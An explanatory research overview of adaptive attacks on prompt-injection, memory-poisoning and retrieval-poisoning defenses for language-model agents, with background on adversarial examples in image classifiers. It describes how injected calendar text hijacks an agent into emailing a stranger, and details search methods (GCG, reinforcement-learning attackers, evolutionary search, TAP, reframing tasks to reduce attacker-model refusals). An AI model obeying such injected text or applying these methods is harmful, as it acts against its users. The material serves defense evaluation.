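# Adaptive attacks on defenses against prompt injection and memory poisoning in language-model agents

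## What is an adaptive attack on a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to read a file, search a calendar, send an email or pay a bill. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that steers it. Developers have built many defenses against such text. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or optimizes against the particular defense it faces, unlike a static attack, which is a fixed text written without regard to the defense. A defense can stop nearly every static attack and still fail against an adaptive one, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found for twelve defenses.

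### A calendar entry from a stranger

A user asks her assistant who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May. Because the assistant is an agent, its model first writes a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Here the request is a calendar search. The software returns the matching entry, and the model processes it, then either calls another tool or replies to the user.

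Now suppose a stranger created the event and put an instruction in its description to send an email to a certain address, which the user never asked for. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides instructions in data the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user. If the agent sends the email, the attack has succeeded. The injected text is everything the stranger wrote in the description, including any words added to make the malicious instruction work. One unwanted email does little harm, but the same kind of attack can make an agent transfer money or delete a file.

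A model can follow instructions in a calendar entry because of the way software feeds it text, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The developer's instructions, the user's question and the tool's result all enter as one sequence of tokens, and only special markers separate them, not the architecture. Training has made the model good at following instructions, and it is likely to follow them wherever they appear. In the paper's example, which is this same calendar case, two quite different automatic search methods each found an entry that made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, agree to send the email.

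Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past rules that the developer trained into the model, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user asks for something harmless, and a third party makes the assistant act against her. Training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to prevent this, because an action such as sending an email breaks none of the model's rules and is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

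The stranger can also aim at a later conversation. Many agents keep a long-term memory of preferences and past tasks, and memory poisoning means planting false or malicious records in it to steer the agent's later behavior. The calendar entry might present the stranger's address as a contact to copy on all future invitations. If the agent stores that, the record can still affect what it does a month later, even if the entry is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacker's job into getting the agent to write to memory, controlling what it writes, and having a later session retrieve the record. Some attacks add a trigger, a phrase in a later query that activates the poisoned record. An ordinary injection has to be in the model's input each time it is to work, whereas a poisoned record only has to be written once. Success is also harder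 to define, because the agent can store the record long before anyone is harmed. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the memory contains the attacker's record or a paraphrase of it.

Retrieval poisoning is a closely related attack. The attacker plants documents in a collection that the model searches, such as a shared folder of event guides, to change the model's answers or actions. A planted document must match the user's question well enough for the search to return it, and must then influence the model.

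### The same defense, tested twice

The assistant's developer might try to block injections by adding a detector, a separate model that checks every tool result and withholds whatever it flags.

In a static test, the tester takes an attack text from an existing collection, pastes it into the calendar entry and asks the agent the question about the event. The text is a blunt instruction to send the email, with emphasis on how important it is. The detector was trained on many similar texts, so it flags the entry and no email goes out. The tester repeats this with other questions and malicious goals, keeping the wording around the goal the same, and reports that no attack succeeded.

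An adaptive test can start with the same text and the same failure, but the attacker then tries to work out what stopped the text. A reasonable guess is a filter that reacts to command-like wording, so the attacker rewrites the entry to make the request look like part of the event's ordinary business. If the filter now passes the entry but the model ignores it, the attacker keeps the tone and changes the stated reason for the email. The attacker continues until some text works or the tries run out.

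Let s(x) be the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal when the entry contains the text x. A static test measures s(x₀) for one text x₀ that existed beforehand, while an adaptive test measures the largest s(x) the attacker can find. If the attacker may also use x₀, the static result is a lower bound on what they can achieve. It gives no upper bound, because even when s(x₀) = 0, the largest s(x) could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

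There are good reasons to doubt that the two numbers go together in practice, even though test scores and later performance often do in machine learning. The well-known attack texts are public and few, and developers use them while they design or train a defense, so a good score on them may reflect little more than overfitting. An attacker also picks inputs on which the defense does badly, whereas the inputs in an ordinary test set aren't chosen that way. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier.

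*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The static attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases. When a second language model rewrote the injected text over six rounds, told only whether each version had worked, the success rate rose to 28.0%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent's model, the rate rose from 0.0% to only 4.6%. The static score was the same for both agents, so it did not predict how much more often the adaptive attack would succeed. A low static score can also be due to the model rather than the defense. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no added defense.

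Human attackers have produced a larger increase in attack success. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, worked with the UK AI Security Institute on attacks against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The team developed its attacks on a random subset of user tasks and measured them on other tasks, so the increase didn't come simply from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. However, the team tested only one model, now old, with no defense beyond the model's own resistance. The result shows how misleading a static score can be in one case, but it isn't enough to estimate how misleading such scores usually are.

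### What to count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It depends on whether a case is one attempt or one scenario, which pairs a user task with a malicious goal. Hofer and colleagues ran their best attack against GPT-5 four separate times on each scenario. It succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios. The per-scenario figure is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly, as a stranger who can send four invitations could.

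CAISI found something similar when it tried attacks for five malicious goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every try at every goal had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 tries would almost always succeed. The 80% average therefore means that some goals stayed hard despite repeated tries, but it doesn't show which ones.

A defense can easily reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero if it doesn't have to keep the agent useful. For example, a filter that deleted every calendar entry would stop an injection hidden in one of them, but the agent could no longer tell the user who is coming to her event. Testers therefore also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the defended agent still completes. They measure it both without an attack and during one, because an injection that fails to make the agent send an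 email may still keep it from answering the user's question.

The query budget is the number of times the attacker may try a text on the defended system. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds of rewriting per target and tried each new text on several user tasks. One of the searches by Hofer and colleagues ran for 800 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, or about 205,000 candidates, on a model that they hosted themselves. These budgets aren't directly comparable, because checking a candidate inside a model takes much less computation than running a whole agent. But a finding that no attack worked is much weaker evidence after six tries than after thousands, so readers need to know the budget to interpret it.

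### What the attacker can see and what they know

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each token of the calendar entry would shift the probability that the model starts writing the email. A black-box attacker with scores can submit entries and see values such as the probabilities of the output tokens or a detector's confidence. Scores help even when every attempt fails, because a fall in the detector's confidence shows that the last rewording made the entry harder to detect. A black-box attacker without scores sees only the final text or action.

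The stranger in the example is probably at the last of these levels, and may see only whether an email arrives, not the agent's reply. But different parts of one system can be at different levels. If the developer uses a detector whose weights are public, the stranger can download it and study it in full, while the agent's main model stays closed.

More access to the model doesn't always make an attack more successful. Against Qwen3-4B, the best black-box search by Hofer and colleagues succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, while their best gradient-based attack succeeded in 24.1%. They attribute the gap to the instability of gradient search when limited to a reasonable amount of computation. A defense that withstands a white-box attack may therefore still fail against an attack that requires less access.

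An attacker's knowledge of a system's design is separate from their access to the model. On design, security researchers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A good cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For an agent, the assumption covers the tools and their formats, the prompt templates and the workings of the defense. Researchers make this assumption partly because designs leak or are published, and partly because a test should measure the strength of the defense rather than the ignorance of one attacker. A defense may still depend on a secret like a key, which its owner can draw at random and replace, but it shouldn't depend on its design staying secret.

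Some adaptive tests assume a less informed attacker. The attacker in AutoDojo knows the general families of defense from the public literature but not which one is running. If this attacker breaks a defense, the defense is weak, but a failed attack doesn't show that the defense is strong, because a better informed attacker might succeed.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. An attacker may not know what the user will ask, and so needs a text that works across many possible questions. Small details can matter too. In AgentDojo's tests of an attack on GPT-4o, addressing the user by the wrong name cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%, while using the correct names for both the user and the model raised it by only about two percentage points.

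### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the results on agents come from *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It has four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging account; a travel agency; and a bank. Each comes with user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The calendar example combines the first user task and the first injection task in the workspace environment, as listed on the *AgentDojo* page of Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests.

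AgentDojo's security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In the 2024 version, the workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 cases. The four environments together had 97 user tasks, 27 injection tasks and 629 cases. Later versions have more, and Inspect Evals lists 14 injection tasks in the workspace alone. Two papers that both report "ASR on AgentDojo" may therefore be based on different tests.

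Each environment contains placeholders for injected text in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the description of an event. The benchmark fills the placeholders that the agent will come across during the user's task, then runs the agent. Ordinary code scores the run by comparing the environment before and after, checking, for instance, whether an email with the right content went to the stranger's address. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

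AgentDojo shipped with four fixed attack texts. The most effective poses as a message from the user and asks the agent to do the malicious task before the original one. In a comparison on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 57.7% of cases, and the other three in between 3.7% and 5.7%. The agent and the goals were the same throughout, so wording alone made a tenfold difference, and a test that uses only one wording is unreliable. Results also depend on how the benchmark is implemented. For the same model and attack text, Inspect Evals gives 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in its own version.

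Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new, adaptive attacks, and did not intend the four texts as a lasting test. They wrote that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack without being robust. Their own "adaptive" attacker only picked the best of the four texts for each case, without rewriting any of them. According to Ma and colleagues, most papers on defenses still test against the fixed texts that came with a benchmark.

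### The kinds of defense

Some developers use structured queries, an input format that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data with reserved tokens, and train the model to ignore commands in the data. Others leave the model unchanged and either add a warning to its prompt or repeat the user's request after the calendar entry. Some filters rewrite the entry before it reaches the agent, and others, called detectors, flag it. Hidden tests give a model a secret task alongside the suspicious data and treat unexpected behavior as a sign of injection. Memory and retrieval defenses screen what an agent stores and what its searches return. Model developers also train models to resist injection, so an agent may have some protection without any added defense. System-level defenses use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. For example,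 an assistant answering a question about a guest list would have no permission to send email.

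## Why does research on adversarial examples insist on adaptive tests?

The demand for adaptive tests comes from research on image classifiers. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defenses for these classifiers and at least partly bypassed 30. Most of the developers had reported good results, and by 2020 nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Given a photograph x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that people won't notice but that makes the classifier give x + δ a label other than y. A common rule lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for those that most increased the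 network's error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images.

The search usually follows a gradient. A classifier has a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when its answer is wrong, and the gradient of L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced an attack that takes a single step, x + ε · sign(∇L), where ε is the largest permitted change per pixel. In the best-known example, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, such a step changes the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Iterative attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and are generally stronger. The one-step attack was meant to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural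 Networks* (2016) points out, but many developers still used it to test their defenses.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Early defenses tried to make classifiers label altered images correctly. When most of these failed, researchers turned to detecting and rejecting the images. Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its developers trained it but has to train a substitute on other data.

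Some detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One such detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger iterative attack that made no attempt to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

The fully informed attacker's search had a different objective. In several cases, it targeted a single function that combined the classifier and the detector. This function had an extra class, "adversarial", which it output whenever the detector flagged the image. An image that this function labels "gibbon" has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

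A detector can look good for the wrong reason. One relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always exactly zero in natural digits but were slightly higher after the usual attacks. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels. The difference didn't exist in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

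The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose label varied from run to run. The first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then optimized each image against many random settings at once and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this took changes about five times as large, though still invisible. They call the detector the only one of the ten defenses that they did not completely break, but they would have greatly overestimated it if they had stopped after their first attempt.

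### Obfuscated gradients

A defense can stop a gradient attack without correcting any of the classifier's errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied how this happens in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One defense they broke, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 changes neither the row nor the classifier's output. The gradient is therefore zero, except at the thresholds where the row jumps and no gradient exists. This gives an ordinary gradient search no direction in which to change the image, even though misclassified images may lie well within the permitted range.

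The attacker can get a usable gradient by replacing the encoding's step function with a smooth function of roughly the same shape. They use this replacement only to compute the gradient, and run the image through the real defense to see how the classifier responds. Each step of the search is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still finds images that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, the encoded classifier kept 50% accuracy under the developers' own attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack used the substitute gradient.

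When a defense is randomized, a gradient computed for one random setting may be useless for the next. One defense resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack on a wider range of settings computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random settings and reduced accuracy to 0%. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense passes an image through a very long computation, but an attacker can approximate the difficult part of the computation or search over a different variable.

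The study covered all nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The study's attacks broke six of those completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Athalye and colleagues included every defense of this kind from the conference, so they can't have picked only the weak ones.

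They also list signs that a gradient is misleading: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing finds errors that gradient search misses, or a black-box attack beats a white-box attack even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Thermometer encoding had shown the last sign from the start. A version that its developers had also trained on attacked images was 80% accurate under their white-box attack but 67% accurate on images altered to fool another model.

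### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests of their own

Developers responded to the criticism by adding adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses that illustrated different ideas. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defense was weak and built an attack for that spot, and they got past all thirteen.

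The results varied by defense. One fell from 55% accuracy to 37%, a large but partial loss, while most of the others ended up no better than a model without the defense.

Often the developers' own attacks had pursued the wrong objective. One defense used a separate detector for each class of object. To get a panda accepted as a gibbon, an attacker only has to satisfy the gibbon detector, but the developers' attack also tried to influence the other detectors, which used up part of the small change it was allowed to make. When Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and raised only that detector's score, the defense's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Other developers had reused an attack built for a different defense or had stopped the search after too few steps.

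Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so no fixed set of attacks can serve as a general test. They compared their results with those of AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, which other researchers had run on four of the same defenses. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

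### Training on attacks

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

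where θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of permitted changes, and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. In practice, the developer runs an iterative attack on each batch of images, updates the weights on the results, and then attacks the updated network.

Precomputed adversarial images exploit the mistakes of an older network. A new network can learn to handle those images and still make other mistakes that go undetected during training. Recomputing the attack against the current network throughout training can find these mistakes, but the attack also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network using the one-step attack with large permitted changes, it learned to handle the narrow set of images this attack produces but had no resistance to iterative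 attacks.

The other adversarially trained defense in the 2018 study shows how large the difference can be. Its developers computed iterative attacks on an earlier model, added them to the training data and used only one-step attacks from then on. It kept 16% accuracy under a strong attack, while the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% under the same limit on changes to the input. The methods differ in the strength and timing of the training attacks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the gap.

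Even the better method gives limited protection. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10. The training also lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Still, Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense and could not refute the claims made for it.

The protection also depends on S. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the limit used in training. The evidence is less clear when the limit applies to the total change across the image rather than to the largest change in any pixel. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept considerable resistance, whereas Athalye and colleagues, citing later work, describe the robustness to other measures of change as limited. Developers who train agents to resist injections can also choose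 between using a fixed set of attacks and searching for new ones during training, but they have no obvious S to train on.

### From images to text

The argument for adaptive tests applies beyond images, to any setting where an attacker can choose an input after studying the defense. Something like an obfuscated gradient can also occur in text. Suppose the calendar assistant's detector stops reporting a confidence score and only accepts or rejects each entry. The stranger loses a useful signal, but every entry that would have passed before still passes.

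The methods from image research carry over less well to language models. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with another word, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. These attacks also need a lot of computation. One standard method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens, whereas the hardest CIFAR-10 attack by Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps. In image research, a black-box attack that beats a gradient attack is a warning sign that the defense hides the gradient. This sign is weaker for language models because a black-box search can beat a gradient attack, as it did in Hofer and colleagues' tests, even if no defense hides the gradient.

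Text also has no agreed limit on the size of a change. Images need one because an attacker who could change every pixel by half the brightness range could turn any picture uniformly gray, and no classifier could recover the label. In an injection, the stranger writes the whole calendar entry, so there is no original to stay close to. Robustness still has a clear meaning, since the assistant shouldn't email the stranger no matter what the entry says. But the developer can't describe the possible attacks as a small region around each harmless entry, and searching or training on all of them is much harder.

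People also play a larger part in attacks on language models than in attacks on image models, because they can write successful attacks directly. For images, a person writes the attack code, but the algorithm finds changes that no human could find by hand. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their competition collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A defense can therefore survive a good automated search and still fail once many people try. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the algorithm, since the competition had more than 500 participants.

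Given these differences, one could argue that the results on images don't apply to language models. Gradient search broke image defenses reliably and with little compute, and no comparable method exists for text, so defenses for language models might hold up much better. If that were right, adaptive attackers should do poorly against them.

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked are the best available test. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of them, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The attackers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, search with a language model, and human attackers, so the weakness of gradient search didn't protect these defenses. The objection is still correct about gradient attacks, since a failed one is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

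The test by Nasr and colleagues is limited because they chose the twelve defenses for variety rather than at random, and two mainly address jailbreaks. More importantly, all twelve depend on a model responding correctly to text that the attacker wrote, and none restricts the agent's actions through ordinary software. The 2018 image study similarly left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs. Neither study provides direct evidence about defenses that don't depend on how a model responds.

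## How does an attacker search for text that beats a particular defense?

Nearly all adaptive attacks on language models follow the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. A stranger who keeps rewriting a calendar entry until the assistant sends an email is following this loop. The proposed texts can come from a gradient calculation, a model being trained to write them, a model that rewrites earlier attempts, or a person.

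An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell a text that almost worked from one that the model ignored. Until an attempt succeeds, the attacker has nothing to guide the choice of the next text. Much of the research on automated attacks is therefore about getting more information from failed attempts.

Nasr and colleagues released their study of twelve defenses in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. The October 2025 version covers three defenses that change the prompt, three that train the model, four detectors and two that use a hidden test. For each defense, the team ran only the attacks it thought most likely to work. It tested eight defenses with evolutionary search and human attackers, three with only reinforcement learning, and one with reinforcement learning and gradient search. It used 80 AgentDojo scenarios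 for the first eight and the original developers' benchmarks for the other four. Readers therefore can't use the success rates to rank the defenses, and can seldom use them to compare attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary GPUs isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since a search can find texts that raise its score without achieving the attacker's goal.

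### Gradient search

The best-known gradient attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for jailbreaks. The attacker chooses a target y, the words with which the model should begin its response, such as a sentence agreeing to send the email. If x is the injected text and c is everything else in the model's input, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | c, x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | c, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

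where the sum runs over the tokens yᵢ of the target. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the whole target.

A token can't change slightly the way a pixel can, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. It estimates how much the loss would fall from swapping in a different token at each position, runs the model on a batch of candidate texts with promising swaps, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from there. Testing these batches brings a standard run to 256,000 queries.

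Hofer and colleagues had to adapt GCG before it worked on agents. A sentence of agreement made a better optimization target than the tool call itself, which is long and must be exact. They also placed 15 optimized tokens on each side of the malicious instruction. On workspace tasks, this succeeded in about 14% of attempts, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came before the instruction and 3% when they all came after it.

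Getting a model to write a sentence of agreement is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, because the model can agree to send an email and then get the address wrong. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) say this mismatch is why methods built for jailbreaks do less well at injection. ASTRA, a white-box attack on models trained to resist injections, targets the model's attention instead.

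The gradient may contribute little. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided token swaps with random ones and changed nothing else, the attack did no worse, succeeding in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for the guided version. The comparison covers only one small model and two of AgentDojo's environments, so it doesn't show that gradients are useless in general. But it helps explain why a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust.

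Nasr and colleagues ran GCG on only one defense, RPO, which adds optimized text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. GCG succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. Gradient search can therefore break some defenses, but the study does not show how well it would work against defenses built for agents.

### Reinforcement learning

In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model learns to write the injected text. Most current versions train it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a given malicious goal, the attacker model writes a group of texts, and each text i earns a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each text with the rest of its group:

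Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Training makes texts with a positive A more likely and texts with a negative A less likely. If one text in a group of eight succeeds, its A is about 2.6 and the other seven each get about −0.4, so the model learns from that single success.

Nasr and colleagues used a model to attack the defended system in sessions of five rounds. In each round, the attacker model received the system's output and a score, then wrote a new text. The best of the five scores counted as the session's result. The researchers ran 32 sessions, or 160 tries, for each test case and used GRPO to update the model across sessions. The attacker model had no safety training, and they gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense.

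The method works poorly when a defense stops almost every attack. If all eight texts fail, every reward equals the average, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one text in a thousand would work, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success. Nasr and colleagues eased the problem by using scores that could rise before an attack succeeded, such as the probability the defended model gave to the attacker's target words. Other teams, without access to such probabilities, have tried three more solutions.

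Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, train the attacker against both an easy model and a robust one. Plain GRPO had reached about 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but almost nothing on models with defenses. Training against the easy model alone didn't help either, because the attacker learned tricks that worked only on that model. Their method, RL-Hammer, gives full reward for a text that succeeds on both models and partial reward for a text that succeeds on one. This lets the attacker succeed early on the easy model while still favoring texts that work on both. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the attacker model's original behavior.

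RL-Hammer's main test was on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. It succeeded in 98% of test cases on GPT-4o, 77% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% on GPT-5, while none of the ready-made attacks exceeded 3% on these models. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its own results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools, the rates were lower, at 51% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

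Training takes about 99,000 tries, with eight texts for each of 310 training goals, repeated 40 times. But the trained attacker model can write texts for new goals, and it often converges on a fixed opening and closing that fit around any malicious instruction, which an attacker could then reuse without the model. Developers have also begun to use RL-Hammer to test new defenses, as in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026).

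Chen and colleagues get a signal out of failed texts by comparing them. Their attack, AutoInject, keeps the best text found so far and asks another language model whether each new text looks more likely to succeed. The reward becomes

R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task succeeded) + γ · (probability that the new text is better)

where α, β and γ are weights. The last term differs from text to text even when every attack fails. The middle term teaches the attacker not to disrupt the user's task, but a real stranger would rarely know whether that task succeeded, and the method can run without it.

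With at most 260 queries per scenario, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The best fixed texts succeeded in 23.6% and 1.6%, respectively. To see which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks without the comparisons, without training, and without either. Against GPT-5-nano, the full attack succeeded in 36.6% of scenarios. The rate fell to 25.0% without the comparisons, 19.4% without training, and 17.4% without either. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the attack still succeeded in 90.5% of scenarios with both parts removed, so an attacker can just sample many texts and keep the best when the target is easy.

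A third difficulty appears once the attacker model has found a few successes. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, observed that it soon starts to repeat the wording of those few texts and stops exploring. They therefore reward variety, but only when variety drops below a set level, because a constant reward for it produced incoherent text. They also give rare successes more weight. When the share of successes r̄ in a group is below a threshold τ, they multiply the A of each successful text by

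1 + (m − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

where m is a maximum such as 5. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and report that it outperformed seven other attacks across 13 benchmarks. Those 13 involve answering questions about documents and similar tasks, though they also report strong results on InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

### Evolutionary search

An attacker can also have a model improve on earlier attempts without changing its weights. Nasr and colleagues keep a pool of past texts and, at each step, show Gemini 2.5 Pro a selection of them with their scores and the target system's responses. Gemini writes eight new versions, and the team tries them on the target system and puts the results back into the pool. The pool is a grid sorted by features such as length, and each cell holds only the best text of its type, which stops one moderately successful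 style from crowding out the others.

Another language model, the critic, examines the system's response and scores the attack from 1 to 10. It might give a higher score to a calendar entry that the agent mentions but doesn't act on than to one the agent ignores. Nasr and colleagues point out that if the score showed only success or failure, the search would amount to random guessing. They also found that output token probabilities were unhelpful as a score here.

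The search used up to 800 queries per scenario, about one three-hundredth of GCG's standard number, although each query here means running an agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, it succeeded in 100% of scenarios, with a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75%, with a median of 58 queries among the successes. AgentDojo's best-known fixed text had succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% against GPT-5 Mini.

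Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler search with a single pool. The more elaborate search did better in a few settings, but they concluded that the choice between them has little effect. All the strategies they noticed in the attack texts were already public. Progress usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so they expect an attacker to gain more from several separate searches than from one long one.

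The best black-box attack in Hofer and colleagues' tests was tree of attacks with pruning (TAP). An attacker model writes three variations of each surviving text, a judge rates them from 1 to 10, and the best eight go on to the next round, for at most five rounds. A run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

TAP's results depended heavily on the model that wrote the texts. When Hofer and colleagues searched for a single wording that would work across many tasks, the wording they found succeeded in 10.7% of attempts on Qwen3-4B with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and in 45.2% with GPT-5. Part of the difficulty was that attacker models sometimes refused to write an attack, in some cases by writing an injection that warned the target not to trust it. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, describing the job as a security assessment and penalizing refusals cut such problems from about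 47% of final results to 23%.

The judge was also unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of the texts it rated as successful failed when the agent actually ran. A tester who reports that an automated search found nothing therefore has to show that the attacker model was attempting attacks and that the judge's ratings were guiding it toward texts that work.

Reinforcement learning may have an advantage over evolutionary search on harder targets. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject, which uses reinforcement learning, with their own version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, using the same query budget. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject succeeded in 42.5% of cases and the evolutionary search in 40.0%, and on another small model they tied. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject reached 36.6% and the evolutionary search 13.9%. The gap might be smaller with the original search, because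 Nasr and colleagues hadn't released their code and Chen and colleagues' version received less information about the target's output. Attackers can also combine several models, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes attacker agents that cooperate.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with about 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place. Its 40 challenges combined AgentDojo tasks with different models and defenses. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. They knew the user's task and the malicious goal, but not which model they were attacking or whether a defense was active.

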